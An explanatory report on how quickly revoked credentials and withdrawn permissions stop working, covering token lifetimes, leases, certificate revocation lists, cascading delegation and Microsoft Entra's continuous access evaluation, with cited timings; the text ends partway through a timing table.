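# How Quickly Revoked Credentials and Withdrawn Authority Stop Working

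## What revoking a credential does, and where the delay arises

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who is acting or what they may do, such as a password, a key or a certificate. Revocation means withdrawing a credential or a permission before it expires. Organizations do it when an employee leaves, when an intruder steals a password, or when a program turns out to have more access than it needs. Giving the order usually takes seconds, but the access often continues for a while afterwards, and sometimes part of it never ends.

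Suppose an administrator disables an employee's account at noon. A program on the employee's laptop signed in at 11:55, and at 12:30 it is still downloading files. When the program signed in, the identity provider, a service that signs people and software in and issues passes that other services accept, gave it a pass good for one hour. The file server accepts the pass because it is genuine and unexpired. It doesn't check with the identity provider, so disabling the account doesn't stop the downloads while the pass is valid. Microsoft describes this behavior in its emergency instructions for cutting off a user of its identity provider, Entra ID. The user can't get new passes, but the old one works until it expires, by default after an hour. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a guidance page from the US cybersecurity agency, says nobody can revoke the hour-long pass. That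 is a little too strong, since Microsoft offers a faster cutoff for applications built to support it.

### Passwords, sessions, tokens, keys and certificates

Every credential has an issuer that creates it, a holder that presents it, and an enforcement point that allows or refuses the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one app access another, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service is the holder, the photo site is the enforcement point, and the issuer is a server that the photo site trusts. Without a credential of its own, the printing service would need her password. She could then end its access only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other service she had given the password to.

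Signing in with a password opens a session, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines as a persistent interaction that starts with an authentication event and finishes with a termination event. (The glossary uses "credential" more narrowly than this report does, for the record that ties an identity to a means of proving it.) During the session, the browser presents a session secret, usually stored in a small file called a cookie, instead of the password, so changing the password does not necessarily end the session.

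Software mostly works with tokens. An access token is a short-lived credential that a program presents with each request. A refresh token lasts longer and goes only to the issuer, which exchanges it for new access tokens so that nobody has to sign in again. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request, often with no expiry date, so it works until somebody disables it. Rotation means replacing such a secret and disabling the old one, which otherwise keeps working. A certificate is a signed document that ties a name to a public cryptographic key, and the holder proves ownership with the matching private key. Browsers use certificates to check that a website is genuine, so news of a revoked certificate has to reach a very large number of enforcement points.

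Most of the delay in the noon example comes from one design choice, between two kinds of token that Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) describe in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. A token can be a reference number that the enforcement point looks up with the issuer on every request, in which case revocation takes effect at the next request. Or it can be self-contained, carrying its permissions and a signature that the enforcement point can check alone, which saves a query each time but leaves the issuer out of the decision. Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, a summary of an essay by Michał Piszczek, points out that a signature proves the issuer once made a statement, not that the issuer still stands by it. The signature can't be removed from a token already in circulation, so revoking the token means either getting newer information to the enforcement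 point or waiting for the token to expire. Short lifetimes are the common compromise because they limit the wait.

### Deleting an account, removing a permission, stopping a process

"Cutting off access" can mean any of these acts, and each can succeed while the other two remain undone.

Deleting or disabling an account blocks new sign-ins but may do little about earlier ones, so Microsoft's instructions give separate commands for disabling the user, revoking the user's refresh tokens and disabling the user's devices. In the web console, the administrator likewise clears a box marked "Account enabled" and then selects "Revoke sessions" on another page, according to Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, also lists disabling a departing employee's system access and revoking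 that person's credentials as separate duties. Even doing both may not end a session that an application started on its own after the sign-in. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* of Temoshok, Richer and colleagues (2025), warns that ending a session at the identity provider "will not necessarily" end the user's sessions at the services downstream.

Removing a permission limits what an account can do but leaves the account working. When the change takes effect depends on when the system next checks permissions. According to myctrl.tools' *Revocation Of Access Authorizations*, which reproduces a control from NIST's security catalog, a user removed from a group may keep access until they next open the file or other object. Someone who already has the document open can keep reading it.

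Stopping a process ends one running program but leaves credentials valid, so another program with a copy of the token can keep using it. Ending a user's session also does not stop everything the user started. The control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-12 Mappings* exempts processes that the user created to continue after the session ends.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a hypothetical case in which an operator does nearly everything right but a cancelled task still takes effect. A program places a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the program's token, and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed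 transaction. Shutting down the worker too may not be the right remedy, because it may also be working for someone else whose authority is still valid. The paper is about AI agents that pursue a task for hours or days and hand parts of it to other programs, but the same problem can arise with any program that puts work in a remote queue.

### Five stages of delay

The time between the moment when somebody should lose access and the moment when they have lost it is, at its simplest, a sum:

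total delay = noticing + deciding + sending + enforcing + finding derived credentials

Noticing runs from the triggering event, such as a theft, until someone responsible learns of it. For a planned dismissal, it is zero. Deciding runs until that person orders the revocation, and it includes any time spent checking whether a working system depends on the key. Sending is the time the order takes to reach the issuer and other systems. Enforcing lasts until the final enforcement point refuses the credential. The holder can still get in if even one point accepts the credential, so enforcement time is the maximum across all points. If eight gateways block the holder immediately and a ninth takes an hour, enforcement took an hour.

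Derived credentials are the sessions, tokens, keys and accounts that the holder created with the original credential, and they may keep working after it is revoked. Lane's examples include a new API key and an extra administrator account. Somebody has to find each one and revoke it separately.

The following timeline is invented, figures included.

| Stage | What happens (invented) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
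| Noticing | An intruder first uses a stolen password on Monday 1 June at 09:00. An analyst spots it on Thursday 11 June at 09:00. | 240 h |
| Deciding | The analyst's manager gives the order at 12:00. | 3 h |
| Sending | The order reaches the identity provider at 12:10. | 10 min |
| Enforcing | The intruder's program renewed its one-hour access token at 12:05. The token expires at 13:05. | 55 min |
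| Finding derived credentials | On Friday 12 June at 16:05, staff find and delete an API key that the intruder created on 3 June. | 27 h |
| Total | | 271 h 5 min |

The program renewed its token at 12:05, after the order was issued but before it arrived, so the program got nearly a full token lifetime on top of the sending delay. The revocation window, the time between the order to revoke and the last moment the credential still works, was 65 minutes, less than half of one percent of the total delay. For a planned dismissal with no derived credentials, the same 65 minutes would be the whole delay. The total assumes that the stages happen one after another, so a response team that looks for derived credentials while the tokens run out will finish sooner.

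Piszczek, in Lane's account, divides the process differently, into the decision, its distribution, its enforcement, and its effects on work already under way. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses six steps: the issuer records the revocation, a transmitter queues it, the receiving side acknowledges it, a receiver stores it, every gateway enforces it, and no forbidden action goes through. Both schemes leave out noticing, which took up most of the time in the invented case. They are more useful for the middle of the process, where an operator can easily mistake confirmation that a revocation was received for proof that it has taken effect.

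Liu and colleagues give a short proof that the mistake is not just carelessness. Take two runs with identical records up to the point where a receiver stores the revocation. In one run every gateway then blocks the holder. In the other, the link to one gateway fails and that gateway keeps accepting the holder's calls. An observer who sees only the records up to storage has the same evidence in both runs and must give the same verdict, so a verdict of "complete" would be false in the second. Only evidence from further down the line, or a stronger assumption such as gateways that block everyone when they lose contact, separates the two. (No message can reach a disconnected gateway, which is one of the limits that theory places on revocation speed.)

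The token revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues allows for a delay during which a revocation has reached some servers but not others. Its protocol returns the same success code whether the token has just been revoked or was already invalid. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, says that a request to revoke all of a user's tokens only "starts the process".

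### Speed and completeness

Suppose a person or program had *n* ways into a set of systems when the order to revoke access went out, and *k* of them no longer work after time *t*. The completeness of the revocation at that time is *k*/*n*, and its speed is how quickly that fraction rises. The fraction can rise quickly and then level off below 1, in which case some access remains.

One company might close nine of ten access routes within a minute but never find the tenth, while another closes all ten but takes a day. No single number can rank the two, because which does better depends on the intruder. The first probably does better against a thief who needs an hour to copy a database. The second does better against a patient intruder, because the first has left residual access, which is access that remains after the people in charge believe they have finished.

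*n* is hard to determine because an organization rarely has a full list of the ways in. One reason, according to NIST, is that many applications create an account when a user first signs in, and these local accounts pile up unless the identity provider later reports that it has closed the user's main account. An account that still works after its owner has left or its purpose has ended is called an orphaned account. Piszczek proposes declaring the list in advance. His "Revocation Completion Time" runs from the central decision until the last route on a named list of gateways, regions, queues and so on has verifiably stopped working, and he counts 99% coverage as a failure if the missing 1% is the payments system. Liu and colleagues also limit their verdicts to registered gateways and a fixed period. Zhu and Wang allow a third verdict besides finished and unfinished, "indeterminate", for cases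 in which evidence is missing. These approaches are honest about their limits, but they still depend on the list being complete, since a route left off it does not affect the result.

The harm from a delay depends on what the credential's holder can do in that time. Piszczek estimates irreversible harm by multiplying the completion time by the rate of accepted actions and the average irreversible harm per action. A program that makes a hundred successful requests a second can make 90,000 in fifteen minutes, far more than a person at a keyboard could.

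### Which evidence measures which stage

Breach investigators often report dwell time, the number of days from an intruder's first access to its detection. It measures only how long detection takes, though it is easily misread as a measure of slow revocation. An organization that revokes credentials instantly could still have a dwell time of months.

The time an owner takes to decide to revoke a credential is harder to isolate. The closest measurement comes from a field study in which researchers tell people that their keys have leaked and then watch how long the keys keep working. Because the warning replaces noticing, most of the measured delay is decision time, provided that the owner read the warning and that a deleted key stops working promptly. Sending and enforcing a revocation are easier to observe from outside with web certificates, because issuers publish their revocations and anyone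 can test whether a browser still accepts a revoked certificate. *Revocation Speedrun* (2023) set out to time each step of web certificate revocation separately.

Token lifetimes in product documentation give an upper limit on the enforcement delay. If a program renews a one-hour token whenever it expires and the revocation order arrives at a random moment, the expected wait is half an hour. When many programs hold tokens, the last one to lose access will usually wait close to the full hour. A live test provides better evidence than documentation. In Piszczek's version, as Lane reports it, the tester issues a credential, uses it through every route, revokes it, and keeps sending requests until they fail on every route. The tester then tries whatever the first session created, and repeats the test with messages delayed and servers restarted.

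Evidence on derived credentials and orphaned accounts comes mainly from breach investigations, audits, surveys and court cases, and is more useful for judging how completely access was removed than how quickly. An audit can compare working accounts with a list of current staff, but only on the systems it covers. Survey respondents can report only the leftover access they know about. Court cases involve former employees who used their access and got caught, so they can show that residual access exists and does harm, but not how common it is. In experiments with AI agents, the experimenters control both ends, so they can follow an order from the issuer through to derived credentials in a single run, but they also choose which routes exist.

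## What theory says about how fast revocation can be

An issuer can't withdraw its signature on a token, because checking the signature is a calculation with the issuer's public key that gives the same result before and after the holder is dismissed. To refuse the token, an enforcement point needs newer information, even if that is just a clock reading later than the expiry time.

Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, trace the difficulty to what logicians call nonmonotonicity, which means that a sound conclusion can stop being sound when more facts come in. Before accepting a certificate, an enforcement point has to conclude that nobody has revoked it. That conclusion is safe only with complete and current information about revocations, and no distributed system can deliver absolutely current information to everyone. Li and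 Feigenbaum suggest reading a certificate as a dated statement: at the time of issue, the issuer believed the contents to be true until a certain date. Such a statement never becomes false. It only gets old, and whoever runs the enforcement point has to decide how old is too old. If the latest evidence that the issuer still stood by the certificate dates from time *f*, and the enforcement point tolerates evidence up to *d* old, then at time *u* it accepts the certificate only if

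*f* ≥ *u* − *d*

If *d* is a day, a certificate can keep working for up to a day after it is revoked, because the evidence may date from just before the revocation. The common designs differ in what they use as evidence and how old it can get.

### Worst cases for three designs

The example figures below are invented. The time that the order takes to reach the issuer comes on top in every row.

| Design | Longest wait after the issuer records the revocation | Example | If the issuer is unreachable |
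|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token | The token's remaining lifetime, at most its full lifetime *L* | *L* = 60 min: up to 60 min, 30 on average | Access continues until the token expires |
| Published list of revoked certificates | Publication interval *P* plus cache time *C* | *P* = 24 h, *C* = 12 h: up to 36 h, 18 on average | Access continues until the cached list expires |
| Check with the issuer on every request | Travel time *r* of the issuer's reply | *r* = 40 ms: up to 40 ms | Access fails at once |

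The average wait is half a token's lifetime if the revocation order comes at a moment unrelated to the program's renewals, the program renews its token only when the old one expires, and every token lasts equally long. A program that instead renews its one-hour token every thirty minutes always has between thirty and sixty minutes left, so the average wait is 45 minutes. Unequal lifetimes also lengthen the average wait. If a program alternates between one-hour and nine-hour tokens, the average lifetime is five hours, but a random moment is nine times as likely to fall within a nine-hour token, so the average wait is 4.1 hours instead of 2.5. With *m* tokens of lifetime *L*, each at an unrelated stage of its lifetime, the last one expires after *L* × *m*/(*m* + 1) on average, which is 54 minutes for nine one-hour tokens.

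Suppose an issuer publishes a new revocation list at 09:00 every day and revokes a certificate at 09:01 on Monday. The certificate first appears on Tuesday's list. A gateway that downloads Monday's list at 08:59 on Tuesday and keeps each download for twelve hours will accept the certificate until 20:59, almost 36 hours after the revocation. The average delay is half that if revocations and downloads come at times unrelated to publication. The delay is shorter if the certificate expires first. More frequent downloads help only up to a point because, as Li and Feigenbaum note, nobody can enforce a freshness rule tighter than the interval between lists.

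*Comparison of Credential Status Mechanisms for the Digital Wallet Ecosystem*, by Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues, describes schemes in which the holder, instead of the enforcement point, obtains a signed proof of good status and presents it with the credential. The enforcement point then needs no connection of its own, but the calculation of how long revocation takes is almost the same, because the proof's validity period replaces the cache time.

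Checking with the issuer on every request cuts the wait to milliseconds, because a request gets through only if a favorable answer was already on its way when the issuer recorded the revocation. This assumes that the issuer answers from up-to-date records. Germenia and colleagues describe a protocol for checking individual certificates in real time, in which the answering server consults an internal list that its operator updates only periodically. The wait then also includes the time until the operator next updates the list.

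Each request also has to wait for a round trip to the issuer. At 80 milliseconds a trip, a task with fifty successive requests takes four seconds longer. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases, because they think that revoking a token that services validate purely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible". Dependence on the issuer is probably the larger drawback. An issuer that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during those minutes nobody can get access to any service. If services kept each answer for five minutes, active users could continue through a short outage, but a revoked token could also keep working for up to five minutes.

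### Leases, and what happens when the network is cut

A gateway that has lost contact with the issuer, like the one in the proof by Liu and colleagues, cannot check whether a credential has been revoked. If it keeps accepting credentials, a revoked one works until the outage ends, and an intruder who can block the link can prolong the outage. If it refuses all credentials, legitimate users lose access, and anyone who can block the link can shut the service down. The general version of this tradeoff is the CAP theorem, under which a system split by a network failure must give up either consistency or availability.

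The standard compromise is a lease, a right that lapses unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it for a different problem, keeping workstations' copies of files consistent with the originals on a server. During a lease, the server doesn't change the file without the workstation's approval. In the paper's example, a workstation runs a typesetting program and gets a ten-second lease on the program's file. It can reuse its copy during those ten seconds without contacting the server, but after that it has to check. When somebody installs a new version, the server waits for every leaseholder's approval or, if one is unreachable, until that lease expires. The workstation also needs a lease on the permission information it uses to open the file, so the same limit applies to a change of permissions.

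An expiring access token is a lease in this sense. (Gray and Cheriton's server holds the change back until the lease ends, whereas a token issuer records the change at once and the old permission lingers elsewhere, but the limit is the same.)

The alternative is to send a notice when something changes, which is faster than expiry if the notice arrives. Gray and Cheriton describe a later version of the Andrew file system that in effect granted endless leases and relied on the server to notify workstations. When a notice failed to get through, a workstation could go on using an outdated copy, so Andrew's designers added a check every ten minutes to limit the damage. Li and Feigenbaum object to revocation by notice alone because an enforcement point that misses the notice may go on accepting the certificate.

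Shorter leases require more renewals, but the savings from lengthening a lease shrink quickly. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a holder that makes *R* requests a second under a lease with an effective term of *t* seconds contacts the server once per 1 + *Rt* requests. At ten requests a second, a five-minute lease requires one renewal for every 3,001 requests. An hour-long lease would require one for every 36,001, which saves almost nothing per request and makes the window twelve times as long. On the file traffic that Gray and Cheriton recorded, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be with a check on every read. Their recording covered only one machine recompiling one program, so the formula is more useful here than that figure.

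Leases depend on reasonably accurate clocks. The effective term is the term the server grants, minus the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for clock error. If the clock at the enforcement point runs slow, an expired lease keeps working there, while a fast clock only causes extra renewals.

Leases still trade freshness against availability, but the trade-off can be calculated. Suppose holders renew their ten-minute leases only at expiry. A four-minute outage then locks out the 40% whose leases expire during it. If they renew every five minutes instead, each has at least five minutes left when the outage begins, so nobody loses access. A revoked holder keeps access for at most ten minutes either way, but the average rises from five minutes to seven and a half.

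Leases also help with completeness. After a crash, Gray and Cheriton's server may have no record of the leases it granted, but if it still has a record of the longest term, it can wait that long, and all the leases will have expired. An issuer that has lost track of its tokens can also wait out the longest term, provided it has stopped renewing them.

### Rivest's case against revocation lists, and the reply

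Certificates can also work like leases, and the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that they mostly should. An ordinary certificate is good until it expires, unless the acceptor hears that it has been revoked. Rivest thought this guarantee nearly useless because the acceptor still has to check every time. He preferred reasonably short-lived certificates that are simply good until they expire. An acceptor who wants fresher evidence can send the holder back to the issuer for a new certificate.

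Rivest's main argument was that the acceptor, not the issuer, should decide how recent the evidence has to be, because the acceptor bears the risk of a wrong decision. For example, an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room may need evidence no more than a day old that somebody still works for the company, and a weekly list can't supply it. Rivest concluded that periodic lists are "wrong". He also proposed a certificate with a guaranteed phase followed by a probable phase. Acceptors could skip checks during the guaranteed phase and, when little was at stake, during the probable phase as well. The guarantee works because the issuer gives up the power to revoke during that phase, so everyone accepts the delay in advance.

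McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, separated Rivest's assumptions about the setting from the properties of revocation lists. They examined three settings and found that a list is the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of them. According to Li and Feigenbaum, they also disputed who bears the risk, arguing that a shopper who sends a card number to an impostor has limited liability, while the merchant's reputation is at stake.

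Li and Feigenbaum agree with Rivest about the risk, mainly because only the acceptor can enforce a freshness rule when it makes the decision. Their view of lists is closer to McDaniel and Rubin's. A company server that checks many employees does well with one list, but a browser that visits a few shops would download a large file for little benefit (browser makers have since turned to compressed lists). Rivest seems to object more to long intervals than to lists. An hourly list with a short cache time would satisfy his badge checker, but a certificate that is valid for a week and can't be revoked in that time would serve the checker no better than a weekly list.

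### When the holder has passed rights on

Many systems let a holder pass rights on to other people or programs, so somebody has to decide what happens to those rights when the original holder loses theirs. Hagström and co-authors published the standard classification of revocations in 2001. As *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) restates it, a revocation is global, or cascading, if it also removes the rights that the holder passed on, and local, or non-cascading, if it affects only the holder. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, gives an example where each is right. If an employee moves to another post, their earlier grants to colleagues should stand, but if a user has abused their rights, the grants they made should be removed.

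In this graph, an arrow means that one person has given another access to a file. Ana owns the file, and Ben and Carla may pass their access on.

```
Ana (owner) ──> Ben ────> Dev
     │           │
     │           └──────> Eli
     │                     ^
     └────────> Carla ─────┘
```

Ben has granted access to Dev and Eli, and Carla has also granted access to Eli. Ana then withdraws Ben's access. If the revocation is non-cascading, only Ben loses access. The system replaces his grants to Dev and Eli with grants from Ana, because Ben can no longer grant access. If the revocation is cascading, Dev also loses access, but Eli keeps access through Carla's grant. Hagström and co-authors call this version weak. In the strong version, Ana also overrides grants by people whose own rights depend on hers, including Carla, so Eli loses access too.

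Now suppose that Ben, not Ana, is the one revoking, and he withdraws his grant to Eli. Eli also has an independent grant from Carla. Her rights don't come through Ben, so he can't override her grant even with a strong revocation. Eli therefore keeps his access although Ben's revocation has fully succeeded. The shared worker that Zhu and Wang describe poses the same problem, with the added danger that it may continue the cancelled work under the other person's authority if left unchanged.

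The outcome can also depend on which of two commands takes effect first. Suppose Ben tries to share the file with Eli for the first time just as Ana orders a strong cascading revocation. If Ben's grant takes effect first, Eli loses all access to the file, including the access Carla gave him. If Ana's order does, Ben's grant fails and Eli keeps the access he got from Carla. Cramer and Casini describe a race of this kind among several flaws in the 2001 definitions, and warn that such flaws can pose security risks.

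Delegation can also lengthen the window. Suppose each holder's program issues one-hour tokens to the next holder, and Ana cuts Ben off just after his program has renewed its own token. Just before that token expires, Ben's program can still issue Dev a new one, and Dev's program can do the same for somebody else an hour later. With *k* links in the chain, the last token expires up to *k* × *L* after the revocation, or three hours for three links. If no token may outlast the one it came from, the limit is *L* again. Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal requires every grant to be no broader than the one before it, which has this effect if the requirement covers expiry dates. They also consider letting the service check every link on each request, which would allow revocation at any point in the chain but take more time for longer chains.

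### The chance of missing one

All these limits apply only to credentials that somebody actually revokes or that expire by themselves. Suppose an organization wants to remove *n* credentials, none of which will expire soon, and its search misses each one with probability *q*. If the misses are independent, the search finds every credential with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one survives is

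1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a search independently misses each credential with probability *q* = 0.001, it has a 99.3% chance of leaving at least one of *n* = 5,000 credentials behind, and it leaves five on average. With 100 credentials and the same error rate, that chance is 9.5%, and it reaches 50% at about 693 credentials. To have a 95% chance of removing all 5,000, the organization would need to miss no more than about one credential in 100,000.

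Independence means that missing one credential doesn't change the chance of missing another. That fails whenever credentials can be missed for the same reason, such as being on a server that nobody put on the inventory. Suppose the 5,000 credentials sit on 50 servers, 100 to a server, and the search misses each whole server with probability 0.001. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that any survive drops to 4.9%, and if any survive, at least 100 do. Two independent searches would reduce the chance of a survivor among 5,000 to about 0.5%, but a second search from the same faulty inventory would probably miss the same server again.

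An intruder makes the result worse than the formula predicts, because they can hide a credential where nobody is likely to look. If the search has a 50% chance of missing that credential, the chance that some credential survives is at least 50%, however carefully staff handle the other 4,999.

Expiry reduces *n* without any search. If 4,900 of the 5,000 credentials are one-hour tokens and the issuer has stopped renewing them, after an hour staff have 100 left to find, and the chance of missing at least one falls from 99.3% to 9.5%.

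## Token lifetimes and revocation delays in standards and products

Standards mostly let vendors decide how long tokens last and how quickly revocation takes effect. A few independent testers have disabled accounts and deleted keys to see how long access lasts afterward.

### What a success response establishes

The OAuth revocation standard of Lodderstedt and colleagues lets a program hand back a token it no longer needs, for instance after the user logs out or uninstalls an app. The program sends the token to the issuer, which checks the program's own credentials, confirms that the token belongs to that program, invalidates it and answers with the success code 200. The code doesn't show that any service has started refusing the token, since the revocation may still be spreading. The program must stop using the token once it receives the code, but a thief with a copy can ignore that rule.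 Lodderstedt and colleagues write that they do not in general intend the standard as a defense against token theft.

The same response code can also follow revocations of different scope. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. When a program asks to revoke a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also revoke those issued under the same authorization. The issuer may leave the refresh token active if the program asks to revoke an access token, so anyone who holds the refresh token can get a new access token.

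The German security company ERNW reports in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) that Entra ID, which issues self-contained tokens, implements neither the standard nor the related one that lets a service check a token's current status. Microsoft left out the status check because it considered the overhead of an extra query on every request too high. Another proposal, a published list of revoked tokens like the lists for web certificates, expired as a draft without adoption.

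An administrator who wants to sign a user out of everything doesn't have the user's tokens to submit for revocation. The *Global Token Revocation* draft on the IETF site lets a security tool or identity provider name the user instead, for example by email address. The issuer must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before it issues more. It should also invalidate access tokens, but it can report success without doing so.

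The draft adds an optional "Session Revoked" message for callers who need to know when revocation is finished. The issuer sends it after revoking all the user's tokens and enforcing the new sign-in. The message comes from the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sharing security events between services. Identity providers usually send such messages to applications to end a session, whereas in the draft the message goes in the opposite direction to confirm revocation. This confirmation is better evidence than the success code, but an issuer of self-contained tokens can't truthfully send it until the services have confirmed the revocation or the tokens have expired.

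The draft is a proposal by one engineer, Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta. The IETF never endorsed it and lists it as having expired in August 2026.

### Documented lifetimes and delays

The figures below come from vendors' own statements.

| Credential or change | Lifetime | Stated delay after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Entra access token | 1 hour by default | Until the token expires |
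| Entra access token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| Entra primary refresh token | 90 days, renewed while the device is in use | No figure |
| Change to Entra group membership or access policy | Not applicable | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates |
| Google API key | No expiry needed | None: the key stops working on deletion |
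| AWS change to a user, role or policy | Not applicable | A delay of unstated length |

The Entra figures come from Microsoft, except the 90 days, which comes from ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the white paper behind the company's article. The white paper takes that figure from other Microsoft documentation. A primary refresh token is tied to one device and obtains tokens for many applications. The Google entry is based on the message Google displays when a user deletes a key. *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, warns that changes to access rights may not be visible everywhere immediately and tells customers to verify that a change has spread before they rely on it.

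Google access tokens last an hour by default, as do the temporary credentials that AWS issues to a program that takes on a role. Kerberos, the older sign-in system inside Windows networks, uses tickets that by default last ten hours and can be renewed for a week. A service normally accepts a Kerberos ticket without consulting the issuer, so revocation may not take effect until the ticket expires, as with an Entra token. But an administrator can block AWS credentials before they expire by changing the permissions behind them.

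The one-hour figure for Entra is slightly low. According to ERNW, Entra adds a random extra period of up to 30 minutes. If the extra time is evenly distributed and a program renews its token only at expiry, a revocation at a random moment takes effect after 38 minutes on average, compared with 30 minutes for a fixed one-hour lifetime.

Removing a permission can take much longer to take effect than disabling an account. If an administrator removes a user from a group, Microsoft's services may take a day to act on the change, because Entra has to copy the new membership to each of them. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions as well. Administrators can also limit how long people keep access to a shared document they already have open.

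### How Microsoft revokes a token before it expires

Microsoft first tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. It then built continuous access evaluation, or CAE, which is based on the Shared Signals messages. CAE became generally available in January 2022. When an administrator revokes a user's access, it works as follows:

1. A program asks Entra for an access token and declares that it can handle an early refusal. Entra marks the token accordingly.
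2. An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens, and Entra notifies the services that subscribe to such events.
3. The program presents its access token. The service checks the token as usual, and also checks whether it has received a revocation event for this user.
4. The service refuses the token and sends a "claim challenge", which tells the program to stop using its stored copy.
5. The program takes the challenge and its refresh token to Entra, which requires the user to sign in again.

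A thief's program can ignore the challenge, but the service will keep refusing the token. Four other kinds of event start the same process: someone deletes or disables the account, someone changes or resets the password, an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user, or Microsoft's detection software rates the user as high risk.

Under CAE, the service keeps a copy of the organization's rules about permitted network addresses and checks each request against them. If a user leaves the office network, the service can refuse the next request without waiting for a message from Entra.

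### The 28-hour token

Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours for programs that support CAE, because events can now end access early. These programs renew their tokens less often and can keep working through a longer Entra outage. Entra Diff's *What changed on this day* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Microsoft's documentation gave a default range of 20 to 28 hours for these tokens.

Microsoft maintains that the change does not affect security. Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that the long token is safer, because an administrator can revoke it at any time, whereas a short token outside CAE keeps working until renewal. ERNW calls it contradictory that a feature meant to stop token theft makes stolen tokens last longer. Its reasons are that many relevant changes are not on the event list and that, by default, a thief can use the token from another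 network.

Which side is right depends on how often revocations fail to reach the service. Suppose a successful event ends access in five minutes, and a missed one leaves the token working until it expires. For a 28-hour token revoked at a random moment, expiry takes 14 hours on average, compared with 38 minutes for an ordinary token. The long token then has the shorter average delay only if fewer than about 4% of revocations are missed. A change that is not on the event list, such as removing a role, is always missed unless the administrator also revokes the user's sessions. If nobody notices that a token was stolen, there is no event, so a thief who has only the access token can use it for up to 28 hours instead of up to 90 minutes. The longer lifetime matters less if the thief also has a refresh token, which can renew access in either case.

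Long-lived tokens are less common in practice than one might expect from the debate. Only 7 of the 33 CAE-capable services that ERNW found issued them. Administrators can also bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in, whatever interval they choose.

### Which services take part

Microsoft's main CAE page covers Exchange Online (email), SharePoint Online (files), Teams and Microsoft Graph, the common interface that programs use to reach Microsoft's cloud data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft later added support for Azure DevOps, a software development service, in 2025 and Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications, in August 2026. In Power Platform, Microsoft leaves the token lifetime unchanged for client programs that can't handle a claim challenge.

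To find out which of Microsoft's own services support CAE, ERNW requested tokens for them through five Microsoft programs with broad privileges, declaring CAE support in every request. It got tokens for 780 services, but the tokens for 40 of them were encrypted and could not be inspected. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5%) carried the CAE mark. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure's management interface, secret store or file storage. The percentage gives an obscure service the same weight as Exchange, so it understates how much everyday work CAE covers. Services also benefit from CAE when a program reaches them through Microsoft Graph.

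Even at a service that supports CAE, a program gets the protection only if it requests a CAE token. ERNW observed Microsoft's own administration website requesting ordinary tokens for Graph. An intruder with a stolen refresh token that is not tied to a device can also request an ordinary access token, which CAE events do not reliably stop. Services outside Microsoft have no public way to adopt CAE, although customers of Microsoft's network security product get some indirect protection. CAE also does not support guest accounts.

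Programs that run without a user have their own identities in Entra, called service principals, and some can read every mailbox in an organization. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits CAE for these programs to requests sent to Graph, and excludes managed identities, a special kind of service principal that Azure's automation tools use. CAE responds when somebody disables or deletes the service principal, or when it becomes high risk. In August 2026 Microsoft published *Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE*, which describes how to cut off such a program before its token expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator marks the program as compromised, and Entra then revokes its access. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within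 minutes* (2026), this takes minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes if the program asked for a CAE token. To stop the program from signing in again, an administrator also needs a policy that blocks risky service principals.

### How fast the early cutoff is

ERNW timed CAE at the four main services. It ran three trials per service for each of eight events, 96 in all. In each trial, a script used a test account's token every ten seconds while a tester triggered the event by hand, and ERNW recorded the time until the service first refused the token.

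| Event | SharePoint and Teams | Microsoft Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes account | Mostly 10–40 s | Mostly 10–40 s | Mostly 10–40 s |
| Administrator disables account | Mostly 10–30 s | 20 s to 2 min | Up to 5 min |
| User changes password | Mostly 10–30 s | Mostly 10–30 s, once 5 min | Mostly about 5 min |
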